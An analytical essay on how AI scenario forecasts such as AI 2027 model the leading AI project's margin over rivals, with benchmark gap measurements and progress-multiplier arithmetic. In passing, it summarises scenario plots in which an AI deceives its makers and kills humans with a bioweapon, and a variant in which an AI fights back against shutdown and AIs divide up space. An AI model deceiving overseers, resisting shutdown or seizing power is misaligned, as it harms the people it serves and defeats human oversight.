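# How AI scenario forecasts model the leading project's margin over its rivals

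## The scenarios and what they mean by a lead

An AI scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step account of how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years and how companies and governments might respond. Several published since 2024 build up to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The forecasts differ in many ways, but in most of them the outcome depends on how far the leading AI project is ahead of the next one. A project with a long lead can pause to check whether its AI is safe, but a project with a rival close behind may be overtaken if it pauses.

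*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is the most widely discussed of these texts. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its invented Chinese rival, DeepCent, almost month by month through 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. A detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but readers can point to the step where it goes wrong. It also contains many particulars that its own writers think unlikely (Lifland put the specific goals that the story's AIs end up with at perhaps 10 or 20 percent). Picking the most likely event every month doesn't solve this. In Lifland's example, something drastic has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month. A writer using that method would never include it, although it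 is slightly more likely than not to happen at least once over two years.

The team could hardly have left out the size of the lead. In the story, a committee of company and government people has to decide in October 2027 whether to stop using OpenBrain's best AI, which may be working against its makers. DeepCent is two months behind. Readers need that figure to judge how hard the choice is, because with a two-year lead the committee could shelve the AI for six months and still be well ahead. The figure also limits the plot. Lifland recalled that the team tried for a while to write a good ending for a world in which a slowdown of two or three months is too short to solve alignment (getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend), but they had trouble coming up with one that seemed realistic.

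### Six texts and their purposes

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* came first. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than humans, and he released the essay on June 4, 2024, according to Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*. The essay argues that the United States should lock down its AI labs against Chinese espionage, build its data centers at home and keep a healthy lead. He hopes America will be so clearly winning that China accepts a deal to limit the spread of superintelligence in return for noninterference and a share of the benefits. He also had a financial interest. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do knowledge work at least as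 well as people) alongside the 165-page text. The essay's forecasts include a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* still listed that forecast as open, with no such project in existence.

*AI 2027*, from April 2025, is a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland, a competitive forecaster, wrote it with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander made the prose readable. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, collected comments from more than 100 people, and said their goal was predictive accuracy. AI 2027's *Summary* describes two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on, and its AI deceives everyone and eventually kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, and a small committee comes to control an obedient superintelligence and uses it in a way that is largely good for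 the world. The title refers to the year the team thought most likely for superhuman AI, though their median was somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the team's timelines slightly again.

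*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a variation on that scenario, published at the start of 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the original. It is signed by Steven, who wrote it in a research training program called MATS. He wanted to see what happens if OpenBrain has two strong American rivals only one month behind it and its AI fights back when the humans try to shut it down. He kept the dates the same to make the two scenarios easier to compare. But he also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and the AIs more persuasive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two main changes. The story ends with three AIs dividing up space and humanity getting a quarter of it.

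Anthropic's *2028*, published on May 14, 2026, is openly a policy paper. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two sketches of the year 2028 to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China and for action against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In one sketch, American models are far ahead and democracies set the rules for AI; in the other, Chinese labs are close behind and Beijing is winning customers around the world with cheaper systems. The sketches describe these outcomes but say little about the events leading to them, and most of the paper is about which laws lead to which outcome.

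*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each, and policymakers are meant to test their plans against all of them. CFG calls the scenarios "not predictive" in its account of the method. The team started with 25 factors, kept nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations. They discarded those that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types, finishing in April 2025. The endings range from an investment slump in which modest, useful AI spreads to everyone, to a world where a handful of firms control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them.

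The newest text, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the post that launched the plan on July 9, explains that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 but the two governments hold it off until 2040, hence the title. The story ends with humanity handing some powers of government to AIs it has good reason to trust, and only then going on to superintelligence. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the exercise, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, including by trying to thwart America. The plan's adoption is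 therefore a wish, but the team presents the effects that follow from it as predictions.

These purposes bear on the lead each author assumes. Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if policymakers act on its proposals, so the figure is not a forecast of what happens if they don't. Anthropic also sells the kind of model that Chinese labs distill, so some of those proposals would help its business. Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month lead to argue for better security. *Plan A* does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead. Its proposal depends on this because a leader with years to spare could slow down alone, which would make a treaty with China far less urgent.

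None of this makes the numbers wrong, since people may well propose a treaty because they have concluded that leads will be short. *AI 2027* has the best claim to be forecasting the lead rather than choosing one to support an argument, though a rival close enough to frighten people does make for a better story. Its writers say they weren't aiming for a particular outcome. By their account, they wrote one period after another until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again, and added the more hopeful branch after finishing the grim one.

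The six texts are also less independent than they look. Three come from the AI Futures Project and share most of their authors or advisers. CFG got informal feedback from the people behind other scenario projects, including the AI Futures Project, and took early cues from a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. If several of these texts agree on a short lead, that is weaker evidence than the same agreement among unconnected authors would be.

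### The terms

The examples in this table come from *AI 2027*.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, or lag | The time since the leading project had the abilities that the follower has now, in calendar months | In mid-2026 DeepCent is about where OpenBrain was six months earlier |
| Progress multiplier | How many times faster a project improves its algorithms with AI help than it would without | At 1.5, one week of work with AI yields as much as a week and a half without it |
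| Progress gap | The same distance as the lead, measured in months of research at the speed humans would manage without AI help | At a multiplier of 10, a two-month lead contains 20 months of such research |
| Compute share | The fraction of the world's AI-relevant computing power that a project or country can use | In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20 percent and all of China 10 |
| Model weights | The file of learned numbers that is the trained AI; whoever holds it and enough chips can run the AI | The file for OpenBrain's Agent-2 is about 3 terabytes, and China steals it |
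| Takeoff | The period in which AI goes from doing most AI research to far surpassing humans at everything | AI takes over OpenBrain's coding in March 2027 and is superintelligent by December |

It is easy to confuse a lead with a progress gap, but the mistake is harmless while AI gives researchers little help. The progress gap equals the lead times the leader's average multiplier over those months. At a multiplier of 1.5, a two-month lead is a gap of three months of human-speed research. In August 2027 of the story, OpenBrain's multiplier is 25. If it stayed at 25 for two months, a two-month lead would be a gap of 50 months, more than four years. A figure like "two months behind" therefore means little without the leader's speed at the time, and Aschenbrenner and Anthropic give their leads only in calendar time.

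The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to run, so it is lower than the speed at which the AIs think. It also applies only to algorithms, which *AI 2027* credits with about half of current AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power, which keeps growing at its normal pace in the story. When OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10, its overall progress is therefore only about five times faster than normal.

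### A lead over whom?

"The lead" may mean OpenBrain's lead over other American companies, America's lead over China, or the gap between the AI a company uses internally and the AI it sells.

In *AI 2027*, the other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain and pose little threat to it. When OpenBrain's managers and the White House argue about slowing down, the rival they discuss is China's DeepCent. In Steven's variation for the AI Futures Project, China starts more than six months behind, but the American companies are so close together that each expects to lose to a domestic competitor if it slows down.

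Aschenbrenner and Anthropic mean a national lead. Anthropic warns that if Chinese labs are close behind, firms in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures. That seems right, but the reasoning also applies to two firms in the same country. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, a small number of labs, all American, share the frontier, with no stated gap of more than a few weeks between them. No single company could therefore use a national lead of 12 to 24 months to work on safety unless the companies agreed among themselves to wait or the government made them.

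CFG treats the two separately, in two of its nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether a single developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, which could give that developer more time to invest in alignment and make it easier for governments to step in. The other is whether the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. CFG thinks a wide American margin could ease arms-race pressures and give Washington more say over safety standards. If an American company is a year ahead of everybody, it is also a year ahead of China, so CFG excluded the combination of a clear front-runner and a narrow American margin, at least for a world without an international agreement. A wide American margin doesn't require a clear front-runner, though, since America could be two years ahead of China with three companies level at the front.

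The gap between internal and public models concerns who knows what the best AI can do. OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027 but doesn't release it. Only its leadership, the team that works on the model, a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies know what it can do. The British government had an agreement to see new models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only release to outsiders as deployment, so the British learn nothing. The public gets nothing comparable until July, when OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of Agent-2's successor. The *Summary* says that the public is already months behind what the companies have internally, and that once AI does the research, a few months will mean a huge difference in ability.

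This also makes the other two leads hard to measure, because outsiders can mostly test only what a company releases. If the leader holds back its best model while the follower releases its own immediately, the gap between released models will be smaller than the gap between the projects. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so a comparison of generally available models that month would have missed it.

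## How large a gap each scenario starts with

Most of the scenarios begin with a leader less than a year ahead. They give different reasons for that gap, and some give none.

| Text | Who is behind, and when | Gap | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Chinese labs, mid-2024 | No figure in months | Western labs have much of the talent and made the key breakthroughs |
| *AI 2027* | Other American companies, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | None |
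| *AI 2027* | DeepCent, mid-2026 | About 6 months | Too little computing power |
| AI Futures Project, close rivals | Two American companies, start of 2027 | 1 month | Several companies were competing for the lead in early 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, close rivals | DeepCent, early 2027 | Over 6 months | None |
| Anthropic | Chinese labs, May 2026 | At least several months | Too few chips, partly offset by smuggling and distillation |
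| Anthropic, first sketch | Chinese labs, 2028 | 12 to 24 months | Washington closes the loopholes |
| Anthropic, second sketch | Chinese labs, 2028 | A few months | Washington leaves them open |

*AI 2027* assumes, without giving a reason, that other companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain, a fictional company invented to avoid singling out a real one. The scenario does explain why the Chinese company DeepCent is behind. In the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, made up of smuggled chips, older chips and domestic ones about three years out of date, and this limits what even a very good company can do.

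Steven extrapolated the one-month gap in the AI Futures Project variation from the start of 2026, when he saw a few companies competing for the lead. He assumed they would still be competing for it in 2027. OpenBrain leads by a month because it is the first to use a new model, Agent-2, in its own research.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives evidence of a gap but doesn't estimate its size. He thought Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs. His one dated example is Yi-Large, a Chinese model that reached the class of OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. He expected the Western advantage in algorithms to become worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger if the labs could keep their secrets, which he doubted. He also contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month lead, but both are hypothetical. He warned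 against dismissing a follower too early, because Google looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

Anthropic starts from a current lead over Chinese labs of "at least several months", which it calls uncertain. It says these labs have excellent researchers but too few chips, and that they keep up by getting American chips through loopholes and by distilling American models. It shows no calculation for its range of 12 to 24 months.

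### What testers have found

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index was American. The index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate in 2026, when it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI considered V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model so far. The evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five areas, as Digital Today reported. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, and the eight months is the time between GPT-5's release by OpenAI in August 2025 and V4 Pro's release in April 2026.

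Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in hacking skills. On 70 narrow cyber tests, summarized in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like American models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on tasks that required carrying out a long attack.

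Then in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It ranked third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). In a text ranking by another evaluator, Arena, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). Opus 4.8 was less than three months old at the time, since Anthropic had released its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in mid-April.

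Later estimates haven't settled on a figure. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gave four months in September. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave up to nine, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. (Distillation is one cause of the small gap, though analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that it isn't the only one.)

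DeepCent's six-month lag therefore looks like a good guess. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast it for mid-2026, and most measurements from around then fall between four and eight months. They don't show that the forecast was right about the cause, since a shortage of chips, weaker algorithms and late access to American models could each produce the same lag.

The measurements make the upper end of Anthropic's range look ambitious. Suppose Chinese labs were seven months behind in May 2026, at the American level of October 2025. To be 24 months behind in May 2028, they would have to take those two years to reach the American level of May 2026. They would be making seven months of American progress in 24 months, less than a third as fast as American labs did, regardless of how fast American labs moved in the meantime. A 12-month lag requires much less of a slowdown, because Chinese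 labs could make 19 months of American progress in the same period.

Europe is in roughly the same position as China by this measure. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, puts European AI companies six to 12 months behind the frontier. It draws on a literature review that ended in November 2025, before the 2026 releases.

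### Turning scores into months

Most people who quote a lead in months have calculated it from scores. The top score on the Epoch index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so dividing a gap in points by 14 and multiplying by 12 converts it to months.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. It scored a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the five-point gap meant that Anthropic seemed to be a little over four months ahead of OpenAI.

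Eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two models together at the top of the index. OpenAI can't have done four months of work in eight days, so it presumably had a nearly finished model when Anthropic released its own. The five-point gap was between Anthropic's newest model and OpenAI's previous one, so it showed how far the best public score had risen but wasn't good evidence of what OpenAI had in-house.

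Converting points to months would be rough even for two models released on the same day. One problem is choosing how many points to count as a year of progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 six and a half months later, a rate of about 27 points a year. At that rate, five points equal just over two months. This comparison is approximate because the index changes slightly as new results come in. The listed score of one older model, GPT-5.2 Pro, differs by more than a point between two of Epoch AI's datasets. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 156 to 167, which spans about 10 months of progress at 14 points a year.

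The measured gap also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones over the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model wasn't clearly better. To judge this, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model won in at least 5 percent of these reruns, Epoch treated it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag was four months by this generous standard and six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright.

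The average difference was 8 points, or about seven months at 14 points a year. Epoch also describes 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same scores therefore support estimates from four months to more than eight. Comparisons of the gap over time should at least use one rule throughout. By the generous rule, the average had been three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so open models had slipped back slightly.

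News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is less useful. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cited a figure of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index in April. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found a "record-low" 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 percent, again the lowest on record. These figures can't all be on the same scale. A small percentage may also correspond to a long delay. The gap of 8 points out of 159 on the Epoch index is only 5 percent, but it converts to seven months.

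### Why the tests can mislead

The timing of releases can distort all of these measurements, as *AI 2027* illustrates. In the scenario's early 2026, several rivals' public models match or beat OpenBrain's Agent-0, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Late that year the others seem to be catching up again, and OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini. Someone who tested public models just before either release would have concluded that OpenBrain's lead was small or gone, although it already had a better model in-house. Averaging over many days, as Epoch does, corrects for the timing of releases but not for models that are never released.

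Epoch AI gives unreleased models as one reason its open-weight figure may be too low. The other is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits that pattern, as it did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's technical report suggested, which The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted. CAISI and *China Daily* each belong to a government with a stake in the result, and DeepSeek has a stake too. Private tests are still better evidence than public ones because the developer hasn't seen them.

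Narrow tests can also mislead. Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests, which cover the visible part of websites and apps, and Axios ran a headline about China erasing America's lead. But by scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. In CAISI's preliminary comparison at the model's release, Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, while the other models' scores came from a wider set.

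The ranking of American companies also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields but found it bad at software engineering. High scores may not mean that a model can do a job well. Hong gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

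AI research is the ability that matters most in the scenarios. A company could be behind at building websites but well ahead at AI research, and most published comparisons would then rank the companies in the wrong order. GDPx includes tasks on AI improving AI, and results on such tasks would be better evidence of which company resembles OpenBrain than a general score is.

### The missing American rivals

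So far, *AI 2027* has been more accurate about China's lag than about the lag of OpenBrain's American competitors. Several American companies are close together in the scores Epoch AI published at the end of May 2026. The last column converts each score gap into time, at 14 points a year.

| Company | Model (2026 release) | Score | Behind GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 159.4 | – |
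| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 156.6 | 2.3 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 (April) | 156.2 | 2.7 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark (April) | 155.1 | 3.6 months |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 (April) | 151.6 | 6.6 months |

The differences among the four American companies are smaller than the uncertainty in their scores, so even their order is doubtful. Including Mythos Preview, which the table leaves out, might have put Anthropic first. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on the index. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier. This evidence fits Steven's one-month gap better than a gap of three to nine months, at least for released models.

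Scott Alexander answered critics who thought the scenario's team was too quick to assume a single American leader. He wrote that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead, and that the team expects AI research to speed up so much that "even a small calendar lead will translate into a big gap in capabilities". A reader who signs as Gatlen replied that this should also apply to DeepCent, the Chinese company in the scenario. Gatlen found it odd that DeepCent remains a serious competitor while a few months behind, if the same gap is enough to make Anthropic or Google DeepMind irrelevant.

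Part of the answer is in the story, where China steals the weights of Agent-2 and has its best companies pool their researchers and chips under DeepCent, while OpenBrain's American rivals get no such help. But Alexander's argument explains less than it seems to, because a rival that starts three months behind and follows the same path will stay three months behind. It automates its own research three months after OpenBrain does, and then speeds up just as much. Its AI will be far less capable than OpenBrain's on any given day, but the gap in calendar time won't grow unless the rival has some other handicap, such as fewer chips or worse ideas. *AI 2027* gives the other American companies no particular handicap at the start, when they are building giant data centers too.

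Gatlen also gives reasons to expect the companies to stay close. Competitors can use OpenBrain's released models, read its papers and hire its staff. Top researchers are scarce, so no company can increase its talent as quickly as its spending. Firms like Google and Meta have the political influence to stop Washington from favoring one company.

The point about released models is strongest early in the story. OpenBrain puts Agent-1 on sale in early 2026, after which a competitor can buy much of the same help with its research. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2 and keeps it in-house. Alexander's argument then becomes much stronger, because the leader has a research tool that its American rivals can't buy. In Steven's scenario OpenBrain also pulls ahead, despite a much smaller starting gap. By the summer of 2027 both of its American competitors are losing ground, one because it has moved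 computing power to safety work and the other because it has kept using a slower kind of AI whose reasoning people can read.

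## How automated research turns months of lead into years of progress

OpenBrain gains so much by keeping Agent-2 in-house because Agent-2 can do AI research. The company's researchers use it to find better training methods, then use those methods to build an AI that helps them more than Agent-2 did. Each round takes less time than the last, provided the help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. A company that automates its research first therefore works faster than its rivals, at least until they automate theirs.

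*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain's progress multiplier at each step.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 works in teams under human managers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 does all the coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 does most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-4 is on the way | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | About 50 |

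The workforce grows far more than the multiplier does. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. But the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because coding is just one part of research. Someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and the experiments need chips. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, but a shortage of computing power for experiments again holds them back.

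If the multiplier rises in a straight line between the dates in the table, OpenBrain still completes about 100 months of human-speed research, or more than eight years' worth, in the eight months from January to September 2027.

### What two months are worth

In mid-2026 DeepCent is six months behind. At a multiplier of 1.5, those six months contain nine months of human-speed research, so the progress gap is nine months.

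By August 2027 DeepCent has stolen Agent-2 and is only two months behind, at the point OpenBrain reached in June. But OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 between June and August, an average of about 17.5, so the two-month lag amounts to a gap of 35 months of progress. That gap is about four times as large as before, even though DeepCent's lag in calendar time has fallen to a third of what it was. In September DeepCent is still two months behind, and the same method gives a gap of 59 months.

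These figures overstate the difference between the two AIs because the multiplier applies only to algorithms. The half of progress that comes from computing power doesn't speed up. Averaging the two halves gives 7.5 months of ordinary overall progress for the six months before mid-2026 and 18.5 months for the two months before August 2027, so the gap grows to about two and a half times its earlier size.

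### When the calendar lag grows

Like OpenBrain's American rivals, DeepCent doesn't fall further behind in calendar time just because OpenBrain speeds up. To see when the lag grows, write P(t) for all the progress the leader has made by date t, and Q(t) for the follower's. If the follower is L months behind, then Q(t) = P(t − L). Differentiating both sides and rearranging gives:

*rate of change of L = 1 − (follower's speed now ÷ leader's speed L months ago)*

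The follower is now making the progress that the leader made L months ago. The lag stays the same if the follower takes as long as the leader did, and it grows by half a month if the follower needs a month for what took the leader half a month.

In August 2027 DeepCent's multiplier is 10, the same as OpenBrain's two months earlier. A multiplier compares a project's speed with its own speed without AI, so whether the lag changes also depends on how fast each company would be without AI. If they would be equally fast, DeepCent is moving as fast as OpenBrain was two months earlier, and the lag stays at two months even though OpenBrain's multiplier has since reached 25. If DeepCent would be half as fast as OpenBrain without AI, which is plausible given its shortage of chips, it is moving half as fast as OpenBrain was two months earlier, and the lag grows by half a month each month.

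In the ending where OpenBrain races on, DeepCent's two-month lag grows to three months by November. If it had grown by half a month per month, it would have reached three and a half months. An increase of one month over three months implies that DeepCent's unassisted speed is about two-thirds of OpenBrain's, but this is a rough estimate because the story gives the lag only in whole months.

The scenario also has DeepCent moving at half OpenBrain's pace in August. If that means half of OpenBrain's current speed of 25, DeepCent is moving at 12.5, faster than OpenBrain was in June. The lag would then be shrinking by a quarter of a month each month, so a follower can be catching up in calendar time even while moving much more slowly than the leader.

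More generally, if an AI of a given ability speeds up every project that has it by the same factor, the multipliers cancel and only the ratio of unassisted speeds is left. Acceleration does increase the progress gap. If OpenBrain's multiplier is 25, DeepCent's is 10, and their unassisted speeds are equal, the gap grows by 15 months of research every month.

The lead can also vanish quickly. *AI 2027* gives the example of AIs that speed up research 100-fold in a field where human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after another five to ten years. The AIs would hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days. If OpenBrain hit such limits in August, DeepCent would close the 35-month gap in two months if its unassisted research speed equaled OpenBrain's, or in four months if it were half as fast. DeepCent wouldn't need to be faster than OpenBrain to catch up, because OpenBrain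 would have stopped advancing.

### Faster and slower takeoffs

The multipliers depend on a guess about how fast the takeoff will be. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level AI soon but a very slow takeoff after it (*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, 2026). In *AI 2027*, an AI that can do the work of the best human coder arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows nine months later, in December. *AI 2027* says the developments of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

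The table below shows the story slowed down or sped up from January 2027 onward, with DeepCent still two months behind. To make the rows comparable, the last column gives the amount of research that the same advance takes in the original story.

| Takeoff | From best coder to superintelligence | Two months of lag, at the story's pace | Progress gap when OpenBrain has its August abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
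| Five times slower | 45 months | 12 days | 9 months |
| As written | 9 months | 2 months | 35 months |
| Five times faster | 8 weeks | 7.5 months | 65 months |

In the slow version, DeepCent's position is about as good as it was in mid-2026. In the fast version, OpenBrain nearly has Agent-4 while DeepCent still has the equivalent of Agent-1.

A slow takeoff doesn't help the follower in every way, though. If DeepCent's unassisted speed is half of OpenBrain's, it loses half a month every month for as long as the race lasts. That adds four and a half months to the lag over a nine-month takeoff and almost two years over a 45-month one. Each month of lead is worth less in a slow takeoff, but the leader has longer to gain more of them. (The follower also has longer to get hold of more chips.)

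The team expected events to move more slowly than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to roughly 75 percent in July. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the length of the takeoff was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. With a two-year takeoff, a two-month lag in the table would correspond to a gap of about 17 months.

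### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In that February assessment, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI's help with research was also behind schedule. By November they had changed their minds, mainly because of a METR investigation at Anthropic.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study in which a small METR team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The team examined results for released and unreleased models, data on staff and training compute, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 people. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

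The public evidence for the doubling is mostly an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

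METR has stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check it. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible precaution for a company with a lead to protect, but it means readers have to take the 80 percent largely on trust.

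Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the research labor. Cotra (2026), who had no part in METR's investigation, works backward from its result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms require both researchers and chips for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. The easiest ideas also run out sooner at the higher speed, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times as much labor. Anthropic employees informally put the figure at about 12 times.

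Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July, Kwa (2026) argued in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The twofold figure is a lower bound, but it is far below 12.

If Cotra is right, Anthropic's multiplier in October 2026 was two to three. OpenBrain has about the same multiplier in the story between late 2026 and January 2027, so real companies would be roughly on the story's schedule.

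A change in training, rather than automated research, may explain the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's scores on the Epoch index separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that doubling to AI research assistants. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. Since each company had one doubling, Anthropic's may just reflect the same change in training, made later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and also attributed it to reasoning models.

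METR's team partly agrees, since they think other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. The dispute is over what has kept progress fast since then, and the answer makes a big difference to the value of a lead. On nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI found a better method, pulled ahead for a while, and lost the advantage when Anthropic started using it too. A company that led because it had better AI researchers would be harder to catch in that way, because it would already be developing its next method when the follower adopted the last one.

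OpenAI's data look more dramatic. In November it published the log-perplexity of 13 models on its own code, which measures how badly each raw model predicts that code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. A multiplier of seven would put OpenAI at the point the story reaches in the spring of 2027.

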